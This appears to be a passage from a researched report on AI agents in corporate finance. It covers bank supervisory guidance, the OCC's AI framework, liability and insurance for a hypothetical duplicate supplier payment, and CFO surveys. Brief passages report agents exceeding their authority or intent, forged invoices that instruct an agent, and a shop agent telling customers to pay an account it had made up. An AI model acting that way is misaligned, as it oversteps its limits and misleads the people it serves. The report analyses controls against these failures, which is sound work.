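Agents also weaken some of the usual searches for fraud. PCAOB standards require auditors to examine journal entries for signs of manipulation, such as postings by people who rarely make them or late entries with little explanation. An agent may post thousands of entries at any hour and attach a fluent explanation to each one. A search for odd posting times would flag far too many entries, and a search for missing explanations would flag none. Auditors would do better to look at entries to accounts the agent seldom uses, or entries made just after a change to its instructions.

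### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

US banks also answer to bank supervisors, whose guidance on managing the risk of errors in models dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new text appears in both the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026).

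The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes software that only follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

These exclusions can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. Suppose a bank uses a fixed rule to flag large transfers, a statistical model to score them for money-laundering risk, and an agent to close the low-scoring alerts. The guidance covers only the statistical model. It excludes the agent, which has the most authority of the three because it decides that nobody will look further.

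Agents are still subject to oversight despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Including agents would have changed little legally, since the guidance contains no enforceable standards and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

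*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, reasonably criticizes the gap as it affects networks of agents. It argues that each model had a named owner and an independent validator under the 2011 guidance, whereas accountability becomes unclear when agents pass work to one another. A bank could fill part of the gap by applying the new guidance's advice to consider how models depend on each other and on shared data. For example, the alert agent depends on the score it receives, so an error in the scoring model would affect both.

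The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects opinions and evidence but imposes no duties.

### What bank examiners ask

The written guidance left agents out, but examiners were already asking about them. Reuters reported in June 2026 (carried by CNA) that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners wanted to know whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and who had the authority to shut it down. They also asked about vendors' subcontractors and the bank's exit plan if a vendor had a security breach.

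By October, the questions were more directly about agents. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking:

- what limits banks place on these systems
- how banks monitor and approve their actions
- whether banks can track and audit agents' decisions
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
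- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how the bank can shut an autonomous system down

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment or didn't respond. Much of the October questioning concerned cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that examiners were reviewing banks' invoice processing. In both months, the sources said regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

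The question about shutting systems down is hard to answer because an agent may be partway through a task. If a bank stops a payment agent halfway through a batch of 480 payments, staff need to know which have gone out, which are waiting and which the agent had already marked as paid. Without that record, restarting the batch could pay some suppliers twice.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

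On November 4, 2026, the OCC became the first federal bank regulator to publish a supervisory framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what others call AI, following a recent executive order. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, which the April guidance excluded.

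The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, regardless of the agent's technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Hsu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they compare a read-only agent with one that drafts wire transfers.

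The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, each appear in two pillars. The last column lists what an examiner might ask about an agent that prepares a bank's own supplier payments.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent change bank details, or only read them? |
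| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | How much could it send to the wrong account before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops a forged invoice from instructing it? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who sees its error rate, and who can suspend it? |
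| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff run the payments without it tomorrow? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendors, internal audit | Has anybody independent tested these answers? |

#### Limits that an examiner can test

Under the first component, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it may access and when it must ask a person. Mayer Brown highlights the OCC's suggestion that banks state these limits in testable terms. For example, "May add invoices up to $5,000 to a payment batch if the bank details have not changed for 90 days" is testable because an examiner can search the log for exceptions, while "Supports efficient supplier payments" is not.

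Activity outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The agent described earlier, which corrects a purchase order to match an invoice, would be an example.

#### Four illustrative tiers

The OCC also gives four examples of risk tiers. The table follows the summary in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
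|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversal, high impact and some or full autonomy | Autonomous payment agent, release of fraud holds, real-time credit decisions |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, while a person monitors | Decisions on money-laundering alerts, messages an agent sends to customers, help with code that changes access to internal data |
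| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions, with mandatory human approval, reversible results and limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research assistance |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data and is fully under human control | General staff questions, general help with code |

The numbering runs in the opposite direction from Hsu and colleagues' scale, where T1 is an agent that helps with single actions on command. A bank that uses both scales should always name the one it is using.

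The examples don't mention the monthly close, reconciliation or posting to the bank's own ledger. An agent that posts clear matches on its own seems closest to Tier 2, because it acts directly and Tier 3 assumes a person approves everything. But a posting is much easier to reverse than a payment, so a bank could argue for a lower tier if the amounts were small. National Law Review notes that the framework has no compulsory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to the tiers, which leaves room for that argument.

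A bank also has an incentive to overstate its human oversight, because more oversight can justify a lower tier. Crowell & Moring warns that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to substantiate the oversight their assessments rely on. The law firm Ballard Spahr says in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to refuse an action. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch would give better evidence of this than counting their clicks.

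The OCC distinguishes approval before an action ("human-in-the-loop") from active monitoring by somebody who can intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). With a payment agent, a bank might have to hold each batch for half an hour before release to give the monitor time to intervene.

#### Testing, failures and vendors

Validating a system once before launch may not be enough if its answers vary or its vendor keeps changing it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that changes to its instructions can also make the original validation insufficient. The framework also notes that an agent can take harmful actions while showing no technical fault. A monitor that checks only whether the system is online would miss a duplicate payment to a supplier. Limits on the number of payments per hour, or a circuit breaker that stops the agent after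 several unusual payments, are better suited to this kind of failure.

A bank generally remains responsible for an agent it buys from a vendor, even if the vendor built the agent on another company's model and the bank has no contract with that company. The bank would therefore want advance notice of model changes and the right to test or switch off the new version.

#### What the framework doesn't require

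The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Much of its language describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) still calls it a useful guide to how examiners may think, and other law firms advise clients to prepare for its themes. These firms sell that kind of advice, but it seems sensible to prepare for questions examiners are likely to ask.

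A "matter requiring attention" is a formal finding that a bank has to correct. Under standards that the OCC and FDIC brought into effect on November 2, 2026, it requires an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the guidance isn't enough. For example, the lack of a written purpose statement for a bank's alert agent wouldn't alone justify a formal finding. But if the agent closes an alert on a transaction that the bank was legally required to report, and the bank files no report, the bank has broken the law and can't use its choice of software as a defence.

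The OCC's framework is for national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. State-chartered banks have other supervisors, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework in September 2026. The OCC expects to revise its framework.

### Brokers, Singapore, the UK and the EU

Other regulators also rely heavily on rules that don't mention agents. Their texts differ in legal force and in whether they reach back-office work.

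| Text | Legal force | Effect on a back-office agent |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's supervision rule (Rule 3110) | Binding on US brokers | Applies whatever technology the broker uses |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance | Lists risks specific to agents |
| Singapore's proposed AI risk guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Would cover agents across a financial firm's work |
| UK model-risk principles (SS1/23) | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved internal capital models | May cover an agent, depending on what it produces |
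| UK Corporate Governance Code | Comply or explain | Covers any agent that forms part of a material control |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding on EU financial firms since January 2025 | Covers the agent as part of the firm's technology |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2, 2027 for listed uses | Mostly doesn't cover bookkeeping or payments |

FINRA is the self-regulatory body for US brokers. Its supervision rule requires them to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep them within securities law and FINRA's own rules, so a broker has to supervise work it gives to an agent. In a December 2025 report, FINRA warned about agents that act without human validation, go beyond what the user intended, or make decisions in so many steps that they are hard to trace. The report creates no new duties, but a broker that ignored its warnings would find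 it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it. The OCC plays down technical sophistication, so a complicated model that only drafts reports might get more attention in Singapore than it would from a US examiner. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance with them when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

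The UK has mostly applied existing rules. Its model-risk principles for banks define a model broadly enough to include qualitative inputs and outputs, so an agent that reads a delivery note and classifies an exception might qualify as a model there. The US guidance explicitly excludes it. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the Corporate Governance Code asks boards of listed companies to declare whether their material controls were effective. This is considerably weaker than section 404, because a board can explain why it hasn't complied and the Code doesn't require an auditor's opinion on the declaration. The October report in Khaleej Times found that UK supervisors were more concerned with how the largest banks would recover from a cyberattack, and were inclined to work with the industry instead of adding requirements.

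The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't include invoice processing, reconciliation or the monthly close. The manufacturer's agent could still become high-risk if the company gave it another job. If it began setting credit limits for customers who are sole traders, it might be assessing individuals' creditworthiness. If it began rating clerks by how many errors they missed, it would be monitoring employees' performance, which is also on the list. A company that plans to use an AI system to score reviewers in planted-error tests should check whether that use is high-risk before the tests start.

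For uses on the list, the Act requires competent human oversight, and companies that use the system must keep its logs for at least six months. Providers must also design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and few other binding rules address reflexive approval directly. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

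Banks in the EU need to control their agents before then. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Supervisors have also asked euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Reuters' sources said significant gaps remained at some firms in October.

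## Who answers when an agent makes an error?

An AI agent can't answer for its errors, because it isn't a legal person and has no money or job to lose. The company that uses the agent usually answers to outsiders for those errors, and may then try to recover its loss from the vendor or an insurer. Executives answer separately for the accounts and, in British financial firms, for the areas they manage. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, and apparently none about a back-office payment, so lawyers mostly reason from older law.

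### A supplier paid twice

Suppose a contractor overhauls one of the manufacturer's production lines in September and sends invoice 4471 for $600,000. A week later it sends a copy with a corrected address, numbered 4471-R. The agent treats the copy as a bill for a second phase of the work, records another $600,000 of maintenance expense and adds the invoice to a payment batch. The treasurer approves the batch. The company reports its quarterly results before the contractor's next statement reveals the mistake.

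Conventional controls miss duplicates like this too. Trustmi (2026), which sells payment-security software, analysed a year of records from a global company that already had duplicate checks. It found that the company had paid 59 probable duplicates, worth about $560,000. In 61% of these cases the two invoice numbers weren't identical, and eight in ten had gone through the standard matching of invoices to purchase orders. Trustmi also says it prevented errors affecting $1 in every $48 its customers pay, and that duplicates accounted for about half of that. At that rate, the manufacturer's $480 million a year would include about $5 million of duplicates. The manufacturer's existing controls might catch many of them, and Trustmi benefits from a high estimate.

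The manufacturer owed the contractor only one payment, so it can normally demand the second one back. It probably can't recover the money from its bank, because the agent used a valid login. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transfers in the US, generally treats a payment order as the customer's own if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. If the contractor refunds the money within a month, the manufacturer loses only some interest and staff time. But if the contractor goes bankrupt and returns only 10% of the $600,000, the manufacturer loses $540,000.

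The quarterly accounts are also wrong. They overstate expense and understate profit by $600,000, which is 4.8% of the manufacturer's average quarterly profit before tax but 1.2% of its annual profit. Under US accounting rules, companies compare a quarterly error mainly with expected full-year profit, so the manufacturer could probably correct this one in its next report without reissuing the old one.

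### The approver and the accountable owner

The treasurer is the easiest person to blame because they approved the payment. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

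The manufacturer's treasurer may have had a similar problem. Suppose the approval screen showed a $600,000 payment to a real contractor, matched to a real order, but did not show that the company had paid the same contractor the same amount a week earlier. Even a careful reader could have missed the duplicate. Disciplining the treasurer would leave the screen unchanged, and the next treasurer could easily make the same mistake.

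An approver has even less control if the agent can change a payment after approval. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Without these protections, the approval might not show what the treasurer agreed to.

The main reply to Elish is Kropp's point that nobody can fire an AI system, so a person has to answer for it. The law firm Baker Botts traces this idea to a 1979 IBM training manual, which concluded that computers should never make management decisions because they can't be held accountable. If a company blames every duplicate on "the system", no one has much reason to add a better check. The opinion piece on model risk in American Banker asks whether a bank could name, without making a phone call first, the person, not a committee or department, who is accountable for each agent in its critical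 processes.

An agent still needs an accountable owner, but Elish's argument is a reason to choose that person carefully. The owner needs the authority to change the agent, as COSO recommends. In this case, the owner might be the accounts-payable manager who decided that the agent didn't need to look for repeated amounts. But if the manager asked for that check in July and the head of IT refused to fund it, the head of IT should answer for the refusal. A junior employee who was named the owner but had no power to stop the agent would just be another crumple zone.

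The treasurer still answers for what they could have done. If the screen had shown a duplicate warning and the treasurer had dismissed it without looking, most of Elish's defence would no longer apply. Either employee would usually face internal consequences, such as a worse performance review or dismissal, because employers rarely recover losses from staff who make honest mistakes.

### The finance chief

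Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the manufacturer's chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any significant weaknesses they found.

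A duplicate payment the CFO didn't know about doesn't make the certification false, because its truth depends on what the CFO knew and the error is probably immaterial. The CFO would be in a much worse position if internal audit had warned in August that the agent could pay renumbered invoices twice and the CFO hadn't reported such a serious weakness. Section 906 separately makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the violation was willful.

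Executives can also lose money without being at fault. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies that have to restate their accounts to recover any incentive pay executives received because of the misstated results. If an agent recorded millions of dollars of maintenance as equipment, profit would look too high, and the CFO might have to repay part of a bonus even if they knew nothing about the error. The duplicate payment wouldn't have raised anyone's bonus, because it made profit look too low.

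#### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The UK holds executives in financial firms responsible for more than the accounts. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regime would apply to a British bank that used the same agent, but not to the manufacturer.

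To penalise a manager under this duty, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity where it happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. One mistaken payment to a contractor probably isn't a breach in itself, but running payments through an agent without adequate controls could be.

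No regulator seems to have publicly penalised a senior manager over an AI agent. The most useful precedent is an IT failure at the British bank TSB. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier responsible for the move. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank examined them properly.

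Firms could easily repeat that mistake with agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. For the third-party systems they considered highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The summary doesn't include the share that also ran their own tests.

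The FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an agent even if a third party supplies it. In guidance published on November 24, 2026, the FCA told managers to understand the AI risks in their areas and provide effective oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work, censure them publicly or prosecute. Its earlier review found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it. Adding governance later had left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

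"Reasonable steps" is harder to define when the person only approves or watches. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) describes a review for the FCA that uses the same five user roles as Feng and colleagues. The review found the regime robust while AI assists people or leads the work under their guidance. It said that once people only approve or observe, the responsible manager may be hard to identify, and it may be hard to prove that anyone had meaningful control. It recommended clearer guidance on reasonable steps, but no new senior roles. The review covered consumer finance, so some of its conclusions may not apply to supplier payments.

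Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise firms to write down what the person overseeing an agent is expected to do and when that person can intervene. They think merely asserting that someone is "in the loop" is unlikely to satisfy the regime. This is legal advice and not a ruling, but it fits the way regulators treated Abarca, whom they faulted for how he had supervised the supplier.

### The company

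The best-known case on a company's responsibility for an automated system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral, and it wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email discussion among lawyers).

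As Business Law Today acknowledges, this isn't a court decision. The chatbot also could only give information, not issue refunds. But the reasoning could matter to the manufacturer. Suppose its agent emailed the contractor to confirm that the second $600,000 was due, and the contractor relied on the email and spent the money. The contractor might argue that it shouldn't have to repay, and the manufacturer would struggle to deny responsibility for the email.

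#### US law on electronic agents

Since about 2000, US law has used the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. Baker McKenzie considers the definition in the federal E-SIGN law broad enough to include modern AI agents. The main state law on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did.

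So if the manufacturer's agent accepts a price increase from the contractor's ordering system, the company can't escape the contract just because no employee read it. But under E-SIGN, the agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the company. Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. PYMNTS reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company authorised the agent's conduct. That would be hard to decide if the agent exceeded a written spending limit but its login allowed it to spend more.

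Under these laws, the manufacturer doesn't owe the contractor a second $600,000, because the agent paid a debt that didn't exist. However, UETA's rule on errors doesn't help the manufacturer much. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that the rule lets people reverse some automated transactions. But its wording protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and has no chance to correct it, not a company whose own agent makes the mistake. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on the ordinary law on mistakes and whatever the parties agreed.

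#### Blaming the machine

Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was partly at fault. If the manufacturer's agent paid the wrong supplier and the contractor sued for its money, the manufacturer couldn't argue that the agent decided by itself, but a contractor that had supplied the wrong bank details might share the blame. The law may change little in practice, since according to a supporting letter hosted by the University of San Diego (2025), it only clarifies a rule that even its opponents accepted.

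English law seems to reach a similar result without a new statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. It isn't binding, but lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect it to influence courts. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises its reasoning on employers. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful act even if the employer did nothing wrong, but this doctrine can't apply to an AI system because it isn't a person. The employer can still be liable if an employee used the system carelessly, or if the employer was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it.

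A claimant therefore has to look for a human failure, unless a contract or statute makes the company liable without one. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still made an error, the person who suffered the loss usually bears it, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. In the duplicate-payment case, the manufacturer itself suffers the loss.

### The vendor

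The Taskforce considered it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer of an AI system, or both, would be liable for harm the system caused autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, this increases developers' exposure as their systems become more autonomous. A duplicate payment is foreseeable. But the Taskforce also said that companies in an AI supply chain will generally share a loss according to their contracts.

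Contracts matter even more for errors that cost only money. US and English courts are often reluctant to let one business sue another for carelessness if the loss is purely financial and there is no contract or other special relationship between them. That makes it hard for the manufacturer to sue the developer of the underlying model, with which it probably has no contract. The Taskforce adds that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for uses they couldn't foresee or that somebody else hadn't tested enough.

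Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that lawyers might also argue that an agent's design was defective because it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. This argument would probably work better for someone with a physical injury than for a company that had chosen the approval settings itself.

#### Authority and warranties

The manufacturer's claim against its vendor depends first on what the vendor promised. Mayer Brown advises banks to write into the contract what an agent is authorized to do, including exactly when it must stop and ask a person. The manufacturer could likewise require the agent to stop if a supplier sends two invoices for the same amount within 30 days. Paying invoice 4471-R would then be a clear breach. If the vendor promised only "efficient invoice processing", it could argue that occasional errors are normal.

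A vendor might also warrant that the agent will stay within these limits. For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests that the parties could limit compensation to material breaches but still require the vendor to report every action outside the agent's authority. Those reports could be worth more than the compensation. If the agent had paid a $900 duplicate in July, a report might have led the manufacturer to fix the problem before September.

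Model changes can shift responsibility between the two companies. If the vendor replaced the model on September 1 without telling the manufacturer, it would be hard to blame the manufacturer for relying on its earlier tests. If the vendor gave the 30 days' notice required by the contract and the manufacturer didn't retest the agent, the vendor could argue that the manufacturer had been careless. The Taskforce says a user's carelessness, such as ignoring a system's warnings or failing to intervene when errors first appear, could reduce damages. Mayer Brown also recommends a formal change process before an agent gets more access or autonomy.

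#### Liability caps

A liability cap may matter more than who was at fault. According to the opinion piece in American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the manufacturer pays its vendor $120,000 a year, the vendor would pay at most $120,000 of the $540,000 loss, even if it was entirely at fault. It would pay the same if a court blamed the manufacturer for a third of the loss and the vendor for the other $360,000. A cap of five times the annual fee would cover the whole loss, but the vendor would probably charge more for it.

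Liability caps don't bind people who never signed the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing Workday, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025, the judge let other applicants join his age-discrimination claim. The case depends on employment law, so it offers little help to a supplier with an unpaid invoice.

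### The insurer

Most business policies don't fit an honest duplicate payment well. The table describes typical cover, and a particular policy may differ.

| Policy | What it usually covers | What it might pay here |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people, or damage to their property | Nothing, because the company lost its own money |
| Crime | Theft and some kinds of fraud | Nothing, unless the second invoice was a fraud |
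| Cyber | Security breaches and attacks | Probably nothing, because nobody broke into the system |
| The vendor's professional or technology liability | Clients' claims that its service caused a loss | What the vendor owes, up to the contract's cap |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against executives | Legal costs if shareholders sue over the accounts, but not the lost $540,000 |

Some of this cover is shrinking. American Banker reports that on January 1, 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies wouldn't have covered the duplicate payment anyway. Exclusions from the cover in the last two rows would matter more. Louise Burke, head of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, says that companies often assume their professional indemnity or directors'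 cover will absorb AI risks, but that AI exclusions are appearing. Some, she says, depend on whether the insurer sees an output as professional advice or as a technology service. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a very broad AI exclusion for directors' and officers' and professional liability policies.

Insurers have also started to sell cover specifically for AI errors. A policy that the start-up Armilla launched with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 can pay out when an AI system performs worse than the insurer initially expected. That could help the manufacturer if a model update doubled its agent's error rate, but it might not cover the duplicate payment if the agent was still getting its usual 98.55% of invoices right.

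The FCA suggests that financial firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Such insurance makes sense for attacks, including forged invoices containing instructions to the agent, but cover for payments made because of deception often has a low limit. Before letting the agent pay anyone, the manufacturer should ask its broker in writing whether each policy covers mistaken payments by an AI system.

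### Documented errors

The public record of AI agents' errors in finance departments is very thin. There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent paying a real supplier twice, and no ruling on who would bear the loss. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because a company has little reason to disclose a duplicate payment that its supplier refunded, and disputes with vendors often end in confidential settlements.

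One of the closest public examples is Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which an agent based on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. For a while, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The sums were tiny, but an accounts-receivable agent that made the same mistake could misdirect a customer's entire payment.

Errors in work that people prepared with AI are better documented than errors by agents. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references, after using generative AI to help prepare it. Deloitte had signed the contract and bore the consequences, as the company did in *Moffatt*.

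A mistaken payment can be expensive even when several people have approved it. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent almost $900 million of its own money. All three people who approved the payment had misunderstood the settings in the bank's loan software in the same way. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court let them keep it in 2021, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

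US lawsuits about generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though probably from a very low base, according to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited by American Banker. Rulings on what agents do are still rare and tend to concern questions other than who answers for errors. In March 2026, a federal court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for users (Wu, 2026). The case was about access under an anti-hacking law, so it doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken order, but it gives a finance department a reason to check a supplier's terms before its agent logs in to the supplier's website.

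According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A duplicate payment that a bank stopped just before release might count as a near miss if the sum was large enough. Firms would send these reports to the FCA, so other companies would learn from them only if the FCA published its findings.

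## How do compliance and risk teams decide what an agent may do alone?

Most companies that use AI agents in finance let them prepare the work and have a person approve the step that commits the company. In a June 2026 survey of finance leaders whose companies had used or evaluated agents, only 11% let agents handle payables with people reviewing only the exceptions. Few companies publish the reasoning behind their limits, but the procedures that exist have a lot in common, and part of the decision is simple arithmetic.

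### What finance chiefs say they would allow

*How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) reports a PYMNTS survey of 60 CFOs at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, conducted between July 15 and 25, 2025. No CFO would give agents unrestricted access to company data and permission to transact. Only 8.3% would allow even moderate autonomy, while 45% would grant limited access and 47% none. The 8.3% is five people, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 18%. The zero and 8.3% figures are often repeated, including in PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*.

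PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), a companion to the report, defines "moderate" as letting the agent use internal directories and carry out tasks with human approval. So apparently none of the 60 CFOs would have let an agent act without approval. Only seven of their companies were using or testing agents at the time, so most of the CFOs were judging agents without having tried them.

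PYMNTS surveyed 60 CFOs again in October 2025 for *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025). It found that 52% would let AI make suggestions on its own about cash levels or the timing of payments, but fewer than a third would let it coordinate the month-end close. The 52% figure hardly shows a change in attitude, because a suggestion moves no money.

The 2026 surveys are larger. Deloitte's *Finance Trends* surveyed 1,434 finance leaders at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. Of these, 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously, but only 14% with fully autonomous agents for more critical ones. The 77% is not directly comparable with the 8.3% PYMNTS found less than a year earlier. PYMNTS asked about access to systems, while Deloitte asked about comfort, which leaders can express without giving an agent any access.

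Avalara's *Agents of Change*, a survey of 1,505 finance leaders in four countries, is closer to actual practice. Avalara sells tax software and agents. Agents worked autonomously in payables at 11% of respondents' companies, in reporting and the close at 14%, and in financial planning at 19%. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* explains that "autonomously" means people review only exceptions, and that the most common arrangement in every process was for the agent to recommend and a person to approve. The survey left out companies that hadn't considered agents, so the shares for all companies must be lower.

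Forrester Consulting's *Building An AI-Ready Finance Function* (2026), commissioned by the payments company Airwallex, also gives a figure of 11%, but for the average share of finance workflows that its 1,279 respondents estimated AI ran with minimal human input. The software company Maximor reports much higher figures in Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs*, with 27% of CFOs saying agents "manage" between half and three-quarters of finance tasks. The figures may not conflict, because an agent that drafts an entry for an accountant to approve could count as managing that task.

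### Who signs off

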